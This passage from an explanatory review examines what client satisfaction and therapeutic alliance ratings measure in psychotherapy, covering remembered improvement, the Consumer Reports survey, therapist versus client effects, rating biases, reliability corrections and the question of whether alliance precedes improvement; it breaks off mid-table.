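Findings differ on whether satisfaction follows improvement or final severity more closely. Viefhaus and colleagues cite one study in which parents' satisfaction followed improvement more closely, and another in which therapists' satisfaction did but parents' did not. In the CSQ-4 study, the .53 and the .46 come from different questionnaires, so the difference between them may be unrelated to final state.

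If the pattern holds, satisfaction ratings are a poor way to compare services whose clients differ in how ill they are at the start. Marta had the same residual gain on the BDI as the client who started at 20, but that client ended up less depressed and would probably be more satisfied. Similarly, a clinic that accepts the most severely ill people will tend to get lower satisfaction scores than one that turns them away, even if it helps its clients just as much.

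### Remembered improvement and measured improvement

A researcher who has no symptom scores from the start of treatment can ask clients afterwards how much they improved, but this is not the same as measuring change. Clients have to remember how they felt months ago, compare that with how they feel now, and decide how much of the difference to attribute to therapy. They may instead start from how they feel now and infer how they felt before.

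Eckert (1986), in *Client-Perceived Therapist Positive Regard and Psychotherapy Outcome*, cites three studies that suggest clients tend to judge therapy more by how they are at the end than by how much they have changed. Their overall judgements of therapy agreed better with their final adjustment scores than with the difference between their first and last scores, even when the question was specifically about the amount of change.

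Eckert then examined how the choice of outcome affects the apparent importance of the therapist. Seventy-seven clients of a university clinic in Michigan completed a symptom checklist before and after therapy. After therapy, they also rated how warm, respectful, accepting and interested their therapist had been, and reported how much the complaints that had brought them to therapy had changed.

| Outcome | r with the combined rating of the therapist |
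|---|---|
| Remembered improvement | .50 |
| Residual gain on the symptom checklist | .18 |
| Raw gain on the symptom checklist | .15 |

The difference between the first two correlations is statistically significant (p < .01). The therapist's warmth was associated with a quarter of the variance in remembered improvement, but only about 3% of the variance in residual gain. Eckert's explanation is that clients who think therapy went well describe everything about it more favourably, including the therapist.

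The sample was small, so the true correlation with residual gain could be anywhere between about −.05 and .39. Eckert also notes that two earlier studies found a significant positive relation with residual gain. Clients in those studies gave their ratings in the middle of therapy and rated the alliance, not just the therapist's regard for them. Clients' views of a therapist may therefore be more informative about symptom change when given during treatment than in retrospect, but three studies with different questionnaires are not enough to be sure.

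Rates of the two kinds of improvement can also differ widely within the same clinic. Of Eckert's 77 clients, 46 described themselves as considerably or very greatly improved. Only 19 met a strict test of recovery, which required a drop in symptoms too large to be measurement error and a final score in the normal range. So at least 27 clients reported considerable improvement without passing the test. Some of them were right, because even someone whose symptoms fell by half would fail the test if they stayed just above the normal range.

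### The Consumer Reports survey

The best-known study based on remembered improvement is a 1994 survey by *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that reviews cars, appliances and services. The magazine sent 180,000 readers a questionnaire that asked about both cars and mental health. About 22,000 replied, and 2,900 of them had seen a mental health professional in the past three years. Macmillan's *Evaluating Psychotherapies*, a textbook chapter, reports that 89% of this group were at least fairly well satisfied. The magazine concluded in November 1995 that therapy helped a great deal and that longer therapy helped more.

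The psychologist Martin Seligman, who had consulted on the survey, became its main defender. Seligman (1995), in *The Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*, argued that randomised trials leave out much of what makes ordinary therapy work. In a trial, patients with a single diagnosis get a fixed number of sessions, usually about twelve, from a therapist who follows a manual. In ordinary practice, people choose their therapist, the therapist tries something else when a technique fails, and treatment usually continues until the client is better or gives up. Seligman thought a large survey could capture these features of ordinary practice.

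The survey measured effectiveness with a score from 0 to 300, made up of three equal parts:

- how much treatment had helped with the problem that led the person to seek it
- how satisfied the person was with the therapist's treatment of it
- how much better their emotional state was now than they remembered it being at the start

Satisfaction made up a third of the outcome score. People who had been in treatment for less than a month averaged 201 points, and those with more than two years averaged 241. A large enough rise in satisfaction alone could produce this 40-point difference. Seligman also reports that longer treatments brought more improvement on the original problem, but this measure too relied on readers' memories.

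Seligman conceded several weaknesses in the survey. It had no untreated group, so it couldn't rule out that people had got better with time alone. Only 13% of readers had returned the questionnaire, although the magazine got the same results when it paid people to reply and raised the rate to 38%. Respondents were also judging from memory. Seligman argued that memory errors might make therapy look worse as often as better, in which case they would add noise to the results without biasing them. He added that surveying people some time after therapy gives the "rosy afterglow" a chance to fade.

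Jacobson and Christensen (1996), in *Studying the Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*, argued that the survey contained few new findings and that these were hard to interpret. Seligman himself had written that only further research could show whether respondents' memory errors were random.

Nielsen and colleagues studied 302 former clients of a counselling centre who had completed the OQ-45, a general measure of distress and functioning, during treatment. At least six weeks after treatment ended, the clients answered the *Consumer Reports* questions, so the researchers could compare remembered change with change recorded at the time. The two were strongly correlated, but clients sharply overestimated how much they had changed.

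Seligman hoped that clients' errors would cancel out, but they did not for these clients. If every client remembers 10 points more improvement than the questionnaire recorded, ranking clients by the improvement they remember still gives the correct order. Their recollections can then show which clients improved more than others, but not how much therapy helps. The survey's most quoted findings were about how much therapy helps, so systematic overestimation would inflate them.

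Nielsen and colleagues also found that clients who had been in treatment longer were more satisfied. However, length of treatment was not correlated with how much clients remembered changing, how far they thought their problem was resolved, or how much their OQ-45 scores changed. Only the satisfaction part of the magazine's score rose with length at this centre, which weakens the claim that longer therapy works better. The claim could still hold for treatments lasting several years, which may be rare at a counselling centre.

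### Satisfied clients whose symptoms have not changed

Mismatches between satisfaction and symptom change are common even when the correlation is fairly high. Suppose a clinic divides its clients into halves twice, once by satisfaction and once by improvement. If scores are bell-shaped and the correlation is .36, about 38% of the less improved half would still be in the more satisfied half. With a correlation of .46, it would be about 35%. The same percentages of the more improved half would be in the less satisfied half.

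Clients also give mixed ratings within a single questionnaire. On the CSQ-8, 87% of the Trondheim patients chose one of the two favourable answers when asked if they would recommend the service to a friend, but 36% chose one of the two unfavourable answers when asked if it had met their needs, so more than a fifth must have done both. They may have thought the service was good for other people, or good in general but not enough for problems as serious as theirs.

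Some clients whose symptoms have not changed are probably satisfied only because their therapist was pleasant, and people have liked whole programmes that did not help them. But symptom questionnaires cover only part of what people want from therapy. A client could leave a violent partner, start speaking to a brother again or stop blaming herself for an old accident without her PHQ-4 answers changing. Pedersen and colleagues make a related point about people with chronic or degenerative illness, for whom good care may not reduce symptoms at all.

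Interviews with clients support this view. According to the website Mad in America, a meta-analysis in *The Lancet Psychiatry* led by Michaela Ladmanová combined 177 interview-based and other qualitative studies from 24 countries. Besides relief from symptoms, clients valued understanding themselves better, feeling more able to direct their lives and participating more in social life. All eight researchers had been therapy clients, and they argue that outcome measures should cover these changes.

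This is a good reason to measure more than symptoms, but not a reason to use satisfaction ratings for the other changes. A high CSQ-8 total doesn't show whether a client has changed in any of these ways. People who say after therapy that they understand themselves better are also relying on memory, like Eckert's clients and the readers of *Consumer Reports*, so they could be overestimating that change too.

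What counts as a mistake depends on what the client is claiming. If Marta said she was much less depressed but her PHQ-9 score had stayed at 19, either her report or the score would be wrong, or she would be comparing herself with a time when she felt worse than when she first filled in the form. If she said she could now talk about the death, the PHQ-9 would be irrelevant to that claim. Researchers could check claims of the second kind by asking about self-understanding and agency before and after treatment, as they already do for symptoms.

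## What a rating measures besides the quality of the help

Marta gave her fifth session 29 out of 40 on the Session Rating Scale. Some of that score reflects what happened in the session. The rest would have been much the same after any other session, because it comes from how Marta answers such questions, how her therapist works, or the clinic as a whole. Anyone who uses ratings to judge the quality of help needs to know how large each part is and which parts are associated with better outcomes.

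### The parts of a rating

Researchers usually treat a rating as a sum:

rating = overall mean + therapist + client + session + error

Suppose that ratings average 34 across Marta's clinic and 35 among her therapist's clients. Marta's ratings averaged 35.25 over her eight sessions. Her rating of 29 then breaks down into the following parts, each relevant to a different question.

| Part | Marta, session 5 | Question |
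|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | 34 | Do clients of clinics with high ratings do better than clients elsewhere? |
| Therapist | +1 | Do clients do better with therapists whose clients give high ratings on average? |
| Client | +0.25 | Among one therapist's clients, do those who give higher ratings do better? |
| Session and error | −6.25 | Does Marta do better after sessions that she rated above her own average? |

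The session and the error share a row because one total isn't enough to tell them apart. Error is whatever would change if Marta filled in the same form again five minutes later. For example, she might put her mark a few millimetres further along the line.

The client part is also a mixture, because Marta may give most people high marks or may get on especially well with this therapist. Van Benthem, Spijkerman and colleagues (2025), in *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health*, point out that researchers could separate the two only if the same client rated several therapists. In individual therapy, each client normally has just one.

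A between-client association, such as the pooled correlation of .278 between alliance and outcome, compares clients with each other, so it combines the therapist and client parts. A within-client association compares sessions of the same client and uses only the last row of the table.

The two associations can even point in opposite directions, as in these invented scores for three clients:

| Client | Ratings of three sessions | Fall in PHQ-9 in the week after each | Average rating | Average fall |
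|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 26, 28, 30 | 2, 1, 0 | 28 | 1 |
| Tom | 31, 33, 35 | 3, 2, 1 | 33 | 2 |
| Leila | 36, 38, 40 | 4, 3, 2 | 38 | 3 |

Leila gives the highest ratings and improves fastest, and Ines gives the lowest and improves slowest. But all three clients improve least after the session they rated highest. This could happen if the clients who were most ready for therapy gave high ratings and recovered quickly, while each client gained most from uncomfortable sessions. A researcher who put all nine pairs of numbers into one correlation would get r = .39 and might advise therapists to make every session as pleasant as possible, which could slow these three clients' progress.

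Real clients don't usually show such a reversal. For example, *The Dependability of Alliance Assessments* (Crits-Christoph, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) found that changes in the alliance from one session to the next predicted later changes in symptoms. But a between-client correlation can't rule out a reversal, however large the sample.

### Whether therapists or clients account for the link

If therapists with higher average ratings also have better outcomes, a clinic might improve its results by training therapists or hiring different ones. If ratings predict outcome only among clients of the same therapist, the clinic may just be learning which clients were likely to do well anyway.

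In *Untangling the Alliance–Outcome Correlation*, Baldwin, Wampold and Imel (2007) said they knew of no earlier study that had estimated both at once. They used data on 331 clients of 80 therapists at American university counselling centres. Clients filled in the WAI before their fourth session and the OQ-45 distress questionnaire at the start and end of therapy. The ordinary correlation was −.24, so clients with better alliances tended to end up less distressed.

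The researchers then split each alliance rating into a therapist part, which was how far the therapist's average rating was from the overall average, and a client part, which was how far the client's rating was from the therapist's average. When a therapist's average rating was 20 points higher, that therapist's clients ended about 6.6 points lower on the OQ-45, after adjusting for their starting scores. A client who rated the alliance 20 points higher than the same therapist's other clients ended only 1.6 points lower, which was not significantly different from zero. The difference between the two effects was significant (p < .01).

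If two clients had identical alliance ratings but their therapists' average ratings were one standard deviation apart, the client of the more highly rated therapist would be expected to end 4.4 points less distressed. Baldwin and colleagues concluded that therapists should monitor their own contribution to the alliance and that clinics should give them feedback on it.

The therapists in this study had only about four clients each, so their average ratings depended heavily on which clients they got. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of 26 points, so averages of four would have a standard deviation of about 13 even if every therapist were equally good at forming alliances. The actual figure was only about 18. This chance variation tends to hide a difference between the therapist and client effects rather than create one, but it makes the therapist effect hard to measure precisely.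 The centres also didn't assign clients to therapists at random.

*Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship* (Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) is a meta-analysis of 827 correlations between alliance and outcome. For each study, the researchers divided the number of clients by the number of therapists. Differences between therapists can't affect the ratings in a study where one therapist treats everyone, but they contribute fully when every client has a different therapist. If these differences influence the correlation between alliance and outcome, it should vary with the ratio of clients to therapists. It did, even after the researchers adjusted for who supplied the ratings, which questionnaire they used, how the study was designed and whether clients had a personality disorder. This evidence is indirect, since studies with many clients per therapist may differ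 from the others in unrecorded ways.

Van Benthem and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a study of 203 clients aged 13 to 23 and 61 therapists in Dutch mental health and addiction services. Clients and therapists both rated the alliance right after the first session. Four months later, the researchers counted an outcome as favourable if a mental health client's problem score was below the clinical threshold, or if an addiction client had used their main substance on fewer than five of the past 30 days.

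Therapists whose clients generally rated the alliance highly did not have better outcomes, but a young person who rated it higher than the same therapist's other clients did was more likely to do well. The odds ratio for a favourable outcome, per extra point on the alliance scale, was 0.98 between therapists (95% interval 0.89 to 1.09) and 1.10 between clients of the same therapist (95% interval 1.04 to 1.16).

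This contradicts the American study less than it seems to. The two intervals overlap, so van Benthem and colleagues can't show that the client part predicts outcome better than the therapist part. Differences between therapists accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the young people's ratings, which left almost no variation between therapists to relate to outcome. A first session may be too early for clients to notice what distinguishes a good therapist, whereas the American clients had already had three sessions. The outcome data were also weaker in one respect, because the treating therapist had to estimate the result for 33 young people.

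Van Benthem and colleagues compared their findings with earlier studies that had also split clients' ratings into a therapist part and a client part. In those studies, the therapist part always accounted for less than 9% of the variance in ratings. The client part predicted outcome in every study, but results for the therapist part were inconsistent. Alice Coyne, in a dissertation at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, also describes the findings as mixed and suggests that the association between ratings and outcome may differ from one therapist to another.

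In *Estimating Variability in Outcomes Attributable to Therapists*, Wampold and Brown (2005) analysed the results of 6,146 clients who saw about 581 therapists in ordinary American practice, and found that differences between therapists explained about 5% of the variation in outcome. A therapist's average alliance rating is the same for all of that therapist's clients, so it can't explain more than this 5%, even if the alliance were the only thing that made some therapists better than others.

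### Stable tendencies and changes between sessions

Marta's ratings also contain a part that stays the same from week to week and a part that changes. The psychologist Sigal Zilcha-Mano calls these the trait-like and state-like parts of the alliance. The trait-like part may reflect a client's general ability to form good relationships. It can help predict outcomes, but it doesn't show that a good alliance improves them, because people who get on easily with others may also recover more easily. Therapists may be more able to influence the state-like part.

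How stable a client's ratings are depends on what the client is rating. *Whose alliance shapes whose appraisal?*, a study of Filipino clients and therapists, collected ratings over a series of sessions. Stable differences accounted for 83% of the variance in clients' ratings of the alliance but only 12% of the variance in their ratings of session quality. A client's rating from one session is therefore a much better guide to their ratings from other sessions for the alliance than for session quality.

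The remaining 17% of the variance in alliance ratings includes both error and real change. If error accounts for about 7%, as it would for a questionnaire with a reliability of .93, real change between sessions accounts for only about a tenth of the variance. The 88% for session quality leaves more room for real change, which matters to a therapist who wants to know how today's session went. But much of that 88% could also be error, and the stability figures alone can't show how much.

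Part of what clients rate as the alliance exists before they meet their therapist. *Therapeutic Change May Begin before the Therapist and Patient Ever Meet* (2025) describes a randomised trial for depression in which 100 patients rated the alliance twice before meeting their therapist and then every week. The change between the first two ratings predicted both how the alliance developed and how much symptoms improved, even after the researchers adjusted for how much patients expected treatment to help and whether they had been in treatment before.

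The paper presents this as a sign that change can begin before treatment does. But the patients had never met the person they were rating, so their ratings must have reflected their expectations rather than the quality of the help. Those expectations were perhaps influenced by their contact with the clinic or by symptoms that had already begun to ease.

Other client characteristics also affect the rating. *A multilevel meta-analysis of client and therapist predictors for alliance quality* (2025) pooled 130 studies, with 12,449 clients, of factors that came before the alliance rating. Clients' readiness for therapy correlated .34 with the later alliance, and their resources correlated .18. A therapist whose clients arrive ready to work will therefore tend to get higher ratings than a colleague who works in the same way with reluctant clients. But the correlation for building rapport was .39,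 so the client's starting point explains only part of the rating.

### Scores near the top of the scale

Most clients give high ratings, and a questionnaire can't register any increase beyond its maximum. Researchers call this a ceiling effect.

*Effectiveness of cognitive behavioral therapy* (Hiltunen, Kocys and Perrin-Wallqvist, 2013) evaluated free therapy at a Swedish university clinic, given by trainees who had studied CBT for one term before they started. Clients' CSQ-8 scores averaged 29.1 out of 32, with a standard deviation of 2.7 and a median of 30. A score one standard deviation above the average would be 31.8, which leaves almost no room on the scale for clients who were even more satisfied.

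The usual CSQ-8 average is about 27, with a standard deviation of about 4. These beginners' higher ratings may partly reflect which clients they treated and which ones responded, since the clinic had advertised for people with minor problems and only 25 of the 35 clients who finished treatment returned the questionnaire. That is still a high response rate for this form. Hiltunen and colleagues cite a review that found rates seldom above 40 to 50%, so many published averages leave out half the clients or more.

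Satisfaction ratings can be close to the maximum before treatment has had time to work. In *Helping Opioid Use Disorder and PTSD with Exposure (HOPE)*, Saraiya, Singal and colleagues (2025) tested a therapy for people with both opioid addiction and post-traumatic stress disorder. Participants completed the CSQ-8 after every session. Their average score was already 27.8 out of a possible 32 after the first session, and it reached 31.2 by session 12. Over the treatment, their scores on a checklist of trauma symptoms fell by about two-thirds, from 42 to 13.

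Satisfaction generally rose, except at session 4, when participants first had to relive a traumatic memory in detail. By then, their symptoms were already significantly lower than at the start. This fits the idea that useful sessions can be unpleasant, but the trial had only six participants and one therapist, who was also the first author. One participant dropped out at session 4, and the differences in satisfaction between individual sessions were small enough to be due to chance.

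Alliance questionnaires have the same problem. In *The impact of the therapeutic alliance on treatment outcome in patients with dissociative disorders*, clients' ratings averaged 5.97 and the highest was 7. In a study of post-traumatic stress disorder, *Therapeutic alliance during trauma focused treatment in adolescent and young adult patients*, clients' ratings averaged 55.6 and the highest was 66.

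Ceiling effects tend to lower the correlation between ratings and outcome. If a third of a clinic's clients give the maximum score, their ratings can't show which of them will do better. Averages also become hard to compare, because a service whose average is already near the maximum can hardly raise it, even if the service improves. Low ratings are more informative than high ones because so few clients give them, which helps to explain the Session Rating Scale's high cutoff of 36 out of 40.

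### Halo and shared-rater bias

A client who likes a therapist often gives high marks for everything, including things the client has hardly thought about. Psychologists call this the halo effect.

*A meta-analysis of multicultural competencies and psychotherapy process and outcome* (2015) covers 18 studies in which clients rated how competently their therapist dealt with matters of culture and ethnicity. These ratings had an average correlation of .75 (56% of variance shared) with other ratings of the therapy, such as the alliance, satisfaction, the therapist's general competence and the impact of a session. Their correlation with outcome was .29 (8% of variance shared).

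Some of the .75 correlation probably reflects real skill, since a therapist who handles cultural differences well may be good at other things too. But the correlation was about as high for each of the other ratings, as we would expect if clients were mostly rating their general impression of the therapist. A clinic that uses five such forms may therefore get nearly the same information from each. The .75 is also likely to be too high, because correlations averaged .67 in published studies and only .28 in unpublished dissertations.

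While halo inflates correlations among ratings of the therapy, shared-rater bias can inflate the correlation between a rating and the outcome. This bias arises when the same person supplies both, because anything that affects all of that person's answers affects both measures. Suppose that clients' mood on the last day of treatment accounts for a fifth of the variance in each of two scores, satisfaction and reported symptoms. The scores would then have a correlation of .20 even if nothing else connected them. Mood matters less when clients rate the alliance in March and their symptoms in June, but a lasting habit of answering cheerfully would still affect both.

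Researchers can check for this bias by taking the rating and the outcome from different people. In the pooled alliance studies, this lowered the correlation only slightly, so the bias can't account for most of the correlation. Zilcha-Mano, Muran and colleagues cite earlier evidence that clients' alliance ratings predict the outcome therapists later report, whereas therapists' alliance ratings don't predict the outcome clients report. A client's rating therefore reflects more than how that client tends to fill in forms. The check isn't perfect, because therapists learn how clients are doing largely from the clients themselves, and a cheerful client may give a cheerful account.

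### Clients and therapists disagree

Clients and therapists agree only moderately on how well they work together. *A meta-analytic examination of client–therapist perspectives of the working alliance* (Tryon, Blackwell and Hammel, 2007) found a correlation of .36 between their alliance ratings across 32 data sets with 2,331 pairs, so the ratings shared about 13% of their variance. Parents and teachers who rate the same child's behaviour agree about as well.

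Clients also gave higher ratings than therapists did, by an average of d = .63, which puts the average client's rating above about 74% of therapists' ratings. This gap is separate from the correlation, because a constant difference between client and therapist ratings wouldn't lower it.

The size of the gap depended on who the clients were and how long they stayed:

| Group | Clients' ratings above therapists' (d) |
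|---|---|
| Mild problems | .79 |
| Moderate problems, with substance use | .96 |
| Moderate problems, without substance use | .22 |
| Severe problems | .24 |
| Therapy of up to 20 sessions | .78 |
| Therapy of 40 sessions or more | .20 |

The therapist's experience made no difference, with a gap of .62 for experienced therapists and .63 for trainees.

Tryon and colleagues offer two explanations for clients' high ratings. Clients with substance use problems often get free treatment, and many of those with mild problems were volunteers or students who paid little or nothing. These clients may have given high ratings out of gratitude or, in free addiction treatment, for fear of offending the therapist. If so, ratings partly measure politeness, but most studies don't report what clients paid, so nobody has tested this properly. The other explanation is that therapists can compare a client with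 all their others, while many clients can only compare the therapist with a doctor who told them what to do.

More recent work mostly confirms the gap. *A meta-analysis of client–therapist perspectives on the therapeutic alliance* (2025) found that clients rated the alliance higher than therapists did across different diagnoses, approaches and stages of treatment. In the study of young people with post-traumatic stress disorder, therapists' ratings averaged 50.0 and clients' averaged 55.6, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. In the Filipino study, however, clients and therapists both averaged 3.53 out of 5.

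Part of the disagreement comes from therapists' rating habits. Van Benthem and colleagues found that 44% of the variance in therapists' ratings reflected how high a therapist tended to score all clients. Therapists who generally reported strong alliances were no more likely than others to get high ratings from their clients (r = −.01). Some therapists are apparently more generous or more confident than others. A supervisor who wants to use therapists' ratings should therefore compare each rating with that therapist's usual score.

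Clients usually rate the alliance higher than their therapists do, so Tryon and colleagues suggest that when a client rates it lower, therapy may not be going well. It makes sense for therapists to watch for this, though the analysis didn't test whether such clients have worse outcomes.

### Measurement error and how many ratings it takes

Halo and shared-rater bias make correlations look stronger than they are. Random error does the opposite, because it adds differences between clients that have nothing to do with the alliance or with their symptoms. If researchers know how reliable both questionnaires are, they can estimate what the correlation would be without the error:

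corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the outcome)

Baldwin and colleagues observed a correlation of .24 (ignoring the sign) between WAI and OQ-45 scores, and they give a reliability of .93 for each measure. To correct for unreliability, we divide .24 by the square root of .93 × .93, which is .93. The result is .26, so the correction barely changes the correlation.

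That reliability only measures how well the answers on a single form agree, not how much people's answers vary from day to day. When people complete the OQ-45 twice, three weeks apart, the two totals correlate at .84. Using this figure for the outcome raises the corrected correlation slightly further, to .27.

The alliance varies between days as well. Crits-Christoph and colleagues used data from 45 clients in therapy for depression and two further samples to estimate how many ratings a dependable score needs. A single rating was only marginally acceptable as a measure of one client's alliance, and reliability above .90 required averaging at least four. If four ratings give .90, the standard formula for combining measurements implies that one gives about .69. Putting .69 and .84 into the correction raises Baldwin's correlation from .24 to .32, and the share of outcome variance it explains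 from 6% to 10%. Crits-Christoph and colleagues used this reasoning to claim, in the subtitle of their 2011 paper, that the correlation "is larger than you might think".

A clinic with one rating per client can't use the .32, because it has to predict from that rating, including its error. Averaging four ratings would help a little. The same figures suggest that the correlation would have been about .27 instead of .24 if Baldwin's clients had each supplied four. Crits-Christoph and colleagues advise averaging only ratings made early in treatment, because later ones may partly reflect improvement that has already occurred.

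The correction also assumes that the errors in the two questionnaires are unrelated. If a habit of answering positively has already inflated the observed correlation, dividing by a number below 1 inflates it further. The correlation of .36 between clients' and therapists' ratings already includes the correction, so applying it again would overstate the correlation. If both forms had a reliability of .90, the uncorrected figure would be about .32.

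Comparing therapists takes far more data than measuring one client's alliance. Crits-Christoph and colleagues estimated that a dependable average for a therapist requires about 60 clients, because therapists account for so little of the variance in clients' ratings. If they account for 6%, an average over four clients has a reliability of only about .20, and an average over 60 has a reliability of about .79. If they account for 0.8%, as in the Dutch first sessions, even 60 clients give a reliability of only .33. A therapist who takes on 20 new clients a year would need three years to reach 60. If a clinic ranks its staff on last month's ratings, the rankings mostly reflect which clients each therapist happened to see.

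## Whether a good alliance comes before improvement or after it

Even a reliable alliance rating can predict outcome without the alliance having caused the improvement. Marta, for example, may have rated the alliance highly after session 3 because she already felt better. Researchers have debated this since at least 1990, and they have four main explanations for the correlation between alliance and outcome, which differ on what comes first.

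| Explanation | Early alliance predicts later improvement | Earlier improvement predicts later alliance |
|---|---|---|
| A good alliance causes improvement | Yes | No |
| Early gain raises the alliance | No, after adjusting for early gain | Yes |
| Each feeds the other | Yes | Yes |
| A third factor, such as expectation or severity, drives both | Possibly | Possibly |

The last row is what makes the dispute so hard to settle, because a third factor can imitate any of the other patterns.

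Early improvement is a serious rival explanation for the link between alliance and outcome because it predicts outcome better than the alliance does. *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues, 2020) cites a meta-analysis in which early improvement had a correlation of .40 with final outcome. If early improvement also had a correlation of .30 with the first alliance rating, that alone would produce a correlation of .12 (.40 × .30) between alliance and outcome, even if the alliance had no effect on outcome. This is about half of the .22 found for early alliance ratings. To produce the full .22, early improvement would need a correlation of .55 with the alliance.

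### The challenge from cognitive therapy

In *Determinants of Change in Cognitive Therapy for Depression* (1990), DeRubeis and Feeley studied 25 depressed outpatients in cognitive therapy, a form of CBT. The alliance in session 2 did not predict how much patients' depression eased afterwards, but later in treatment, patients who had already improved more had better alliances.

*The Temporal Relation of Adherence and Alliance to Symptom Change* (Feeley, DeRubeis and Gelfand, 1999) repeated the study with another 25 patients, about half of whom also took an antidepressant. Trained students who did not know the outcomes rated the alliance from tapes of session 2, one session from weeks 7 to 9 and one from weeks 10 to 12. Patients completed the BDI before every session, so the researchers could separate improvement before a rated session from improvement after it.

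The alliance in session 2 correlated −.27 with later improvement, so patients with better alliances improved slightly less. Given the sample size, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −.60 to .14. Earlier improvement correlated .39 with the alliance in weeks 7 to 9, where the true value could be from about −.02 to .69, and .15 with the alliance in weeks 10 to 12. None of the three correlations was statistically significant. These results count against a large benefit from the early alliance in this group, but they are weak evidence that improvement strengthens the alliance.

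The therapist's use of concrete, problem-focused techniques in session 2 predicted later improvement (r = .39). Feeley and colleagues concluded that the alliance, if related to outcome at all, looked more like a result of improvement than a cause of it.

Castonguay and colleagues had reached the opposite result with patients from the same trial, reporting a significant positive relation between alliance and outcome. But they compared alliance ratings from sessions 4 to 7 with patients' final BDI scores, which also reflected improvement from before the rating. As Feeley and colleagues point out, this method can't rule out that the improvement came first.

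### Replies from larger studies

Gaston, Marmar and colleagues (1991), in *Alliance Prediction of Outcome Beyond in-Treatment Symptomatic Change*, had already tried to account for early improvement. They predicted final BDI scores first from the starting score, then from the change up to the alliance rating, and finally from the alliance. Across all 54 older adults in the study, the alliance explained another 5 to 18% of the variance, which was not statistically significant. Within single treatments it explained 19 to 32% at session 5 and 36 to 57% at session 15, but these groups were small because the patients were divided among several treatments. In a group of 18, two predictors unrelated to outcome would typically explain more than a tenth of the remaining variance by chance.

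In *Alliance Predicts Patients' Outcome Beyond In-Treatment Change in Symptoms* (2000), Barber, Connolly and colleagues studied 86 people in psychodynamic therapy for anxiety, chronic depression or a personality disorder. The alliance predicted later improvement even after they adjusted for earlier improvement. Earlier improvement also predicted the alliance later in treatment, so the study supports effects in both directions. A year earlier, Barber and another team made the same adjustment in a large sample of people dependent on cocaine and found no link between the alliance and later change.

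*Therapeutic Alliance in Depression Treatment* (Klein, Schwartz and colleagues, 2003) reports on a much larger sample of 367 patients with chronic depression. The patients received a structured 12-week therapy, alone or with an antidepressant, and rated the alliance in weeks 2, 6 and 12. Interviewers who didn't know which treatment a patient was receiving rated the depression on the Hamilton scale, so shared-rater bias is unlikely to explain the results.

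Patients with a better alliance in week 2 improved faster from week 3 onwards, even after the researchers adjusted for depression scores from the first two weeks. For each extra point on the alliance questionnaire, scores on the Hamilton depression scale fell by an extra 0.013 points a week. A patient one standard deviation (12 points) above the average alliance score would improve by about 0.16 points more each week, or 1.4 points more over the remaining nine weeks, though the true difference could be from about 0.3 to 2.5 points. The average improvement over those nine weeks was 9 points.

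Neither initial severity nor improvement in the first week predicted the alliance. Improvement up to week 4 didn't predict the alliance in week 6, but improvement up to week 10 did predict the alliance in week 12. A patient whose Hamilton depression score was 10 points lower than expected by week 10 rated the alliance about 2.3 points higher, or a fifth of a standard deviation.

Patients randomly assigned to therapy plus medication also rated their psychotherapist about 3 points higher in week 2 than patients assigned to therapy alone. A different clinician managed the medication, so the psychotherapist's own work does not obviously explain the difference. Klein and colleagues had suggested that medication might bring faster relief, or that attention from two professionals might create a halo effect. The comparison is imperfect because 87% of patients in the combined treatment supplied a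 rating, but only 74% of those in therapy alone did.

### Adjusting for differences between clients

Some clients may find it easier both to get on with a therapist and to recover, which could contribute to the link between alliance and outcome. Klein and colleagues adjusted for eight client characteristics, including how long the depression had lasted, personality disorder, social functioning and childhood abuse, and the alliance effect hardly changed. None of the eight correlated significantly with the early alliance, so they could not have accounted for much of its link with outcome.

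In their 2020 meta-analysis of adjusted correlations, Flückiger and colleagues collected 125 results from 60 samples with 6,061 participants. They compared correlations before and after three kinds of adjustment:

- for characteristics at intake (35 samples)
- for other processes during treatment, such as how closely and how skilfully the therapist followed the method (13 samples)
- for both (24 samples)

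With or without adjustment, the average correlations ranged from .23 to .31, so no adjustment lowered the average by more than .08. The researchers concluded that the alliance predicts outcome independently of the factors they adjusted for.

This is good evidence that the usual intake measures do not explain the correlation. It is weaker evidence about whether early improvement does, because adjusting for a client's symptoms at intake does not account for any improvement between intake and the alliance rating. It also can't rule out an explanation based on characteristics that researchers measured badly or not at all. But some adjustments may remove too much. If a good alliance helps because it lets the therapist carry out the treatment properly, adjusting for how well the therapist did so removes part of the alliance's effect.

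### Comparing a client with themselves

Researchers can avoid listing every stable difference between clients by comparing each client only with that client's own average. They usually do this with a cross-lagged model, which uses each measure to predict the other at a later time. The meta-analysis by Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues uses a version of this model.

1. Clients report their symptoms at the start of each session and rate the alliance at the end.
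2. The researcher subtracts each client's own average from that client's scores and divides by the client's own standard deviation. A symptom score of 1 now means that the client felt one standard deviation worse than usual for them.
3. The researcher predicts symptoms at the next session from the alliance and symptoms at this one.
4. The researcher predicts the alliance at this session from today's symptoms and the alliance at the previous session.

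Steps 3 and 4 correspond to two equations, where S is symptoms, A is the alliance and t is the session number:

S(t+1) = b₀ + b₁A(t) + b₂S(t) + error

A(t) = c₀ + c₁S(t) + c₂A(t−1) + error

If b₁ is negative, sessions with a better alliance than usual tend to precede milder symptoms. If c₁ is negative, clients tend to rate the alliance lower than usual on days when they arrive with worse symptoms. The terms b₂S(t) and c₂A(t−1) adjust for the client's existing symptoms and previous alliance rating, so that an earlier improvement isn't mistaken for an effect of the current week.

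Over her first seven sessions, Marta's ratings on the Session Rating Scale averaged 34.7 and her PHQ-9 scores averaged 14.6. She rated session 5 at 29, which was 5.7 points below her average, and her PHQ-9 score a week later was 12, which was 2.6 points below her average. This pair goes against the idea that a good alliance precedes improvement. The pair from sessions 3 and 4 weakly fits it, because her rating for session 3 was 2.3 points above her average and her PHQ-9 score at session 4 was 0.6 points below her average. The model combines thousands of such pairs.

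Subtracting Marta's average removes the effect of anything about her that stays the same during those sessions, such as her personality, her history or a habit of giving high ratings.

### Effects in both directions, and their size

Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues obtained data on 5,350 patients from 17 samples in nine countries and applied the same model to each sample. They used data only from sessions 1 to 7, about five sessions per patient.

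| Path | Coefficient | 95% interval | Usual time between measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance to next symptoms (b₁) | −.065 | −.092 to −.038 | One week |
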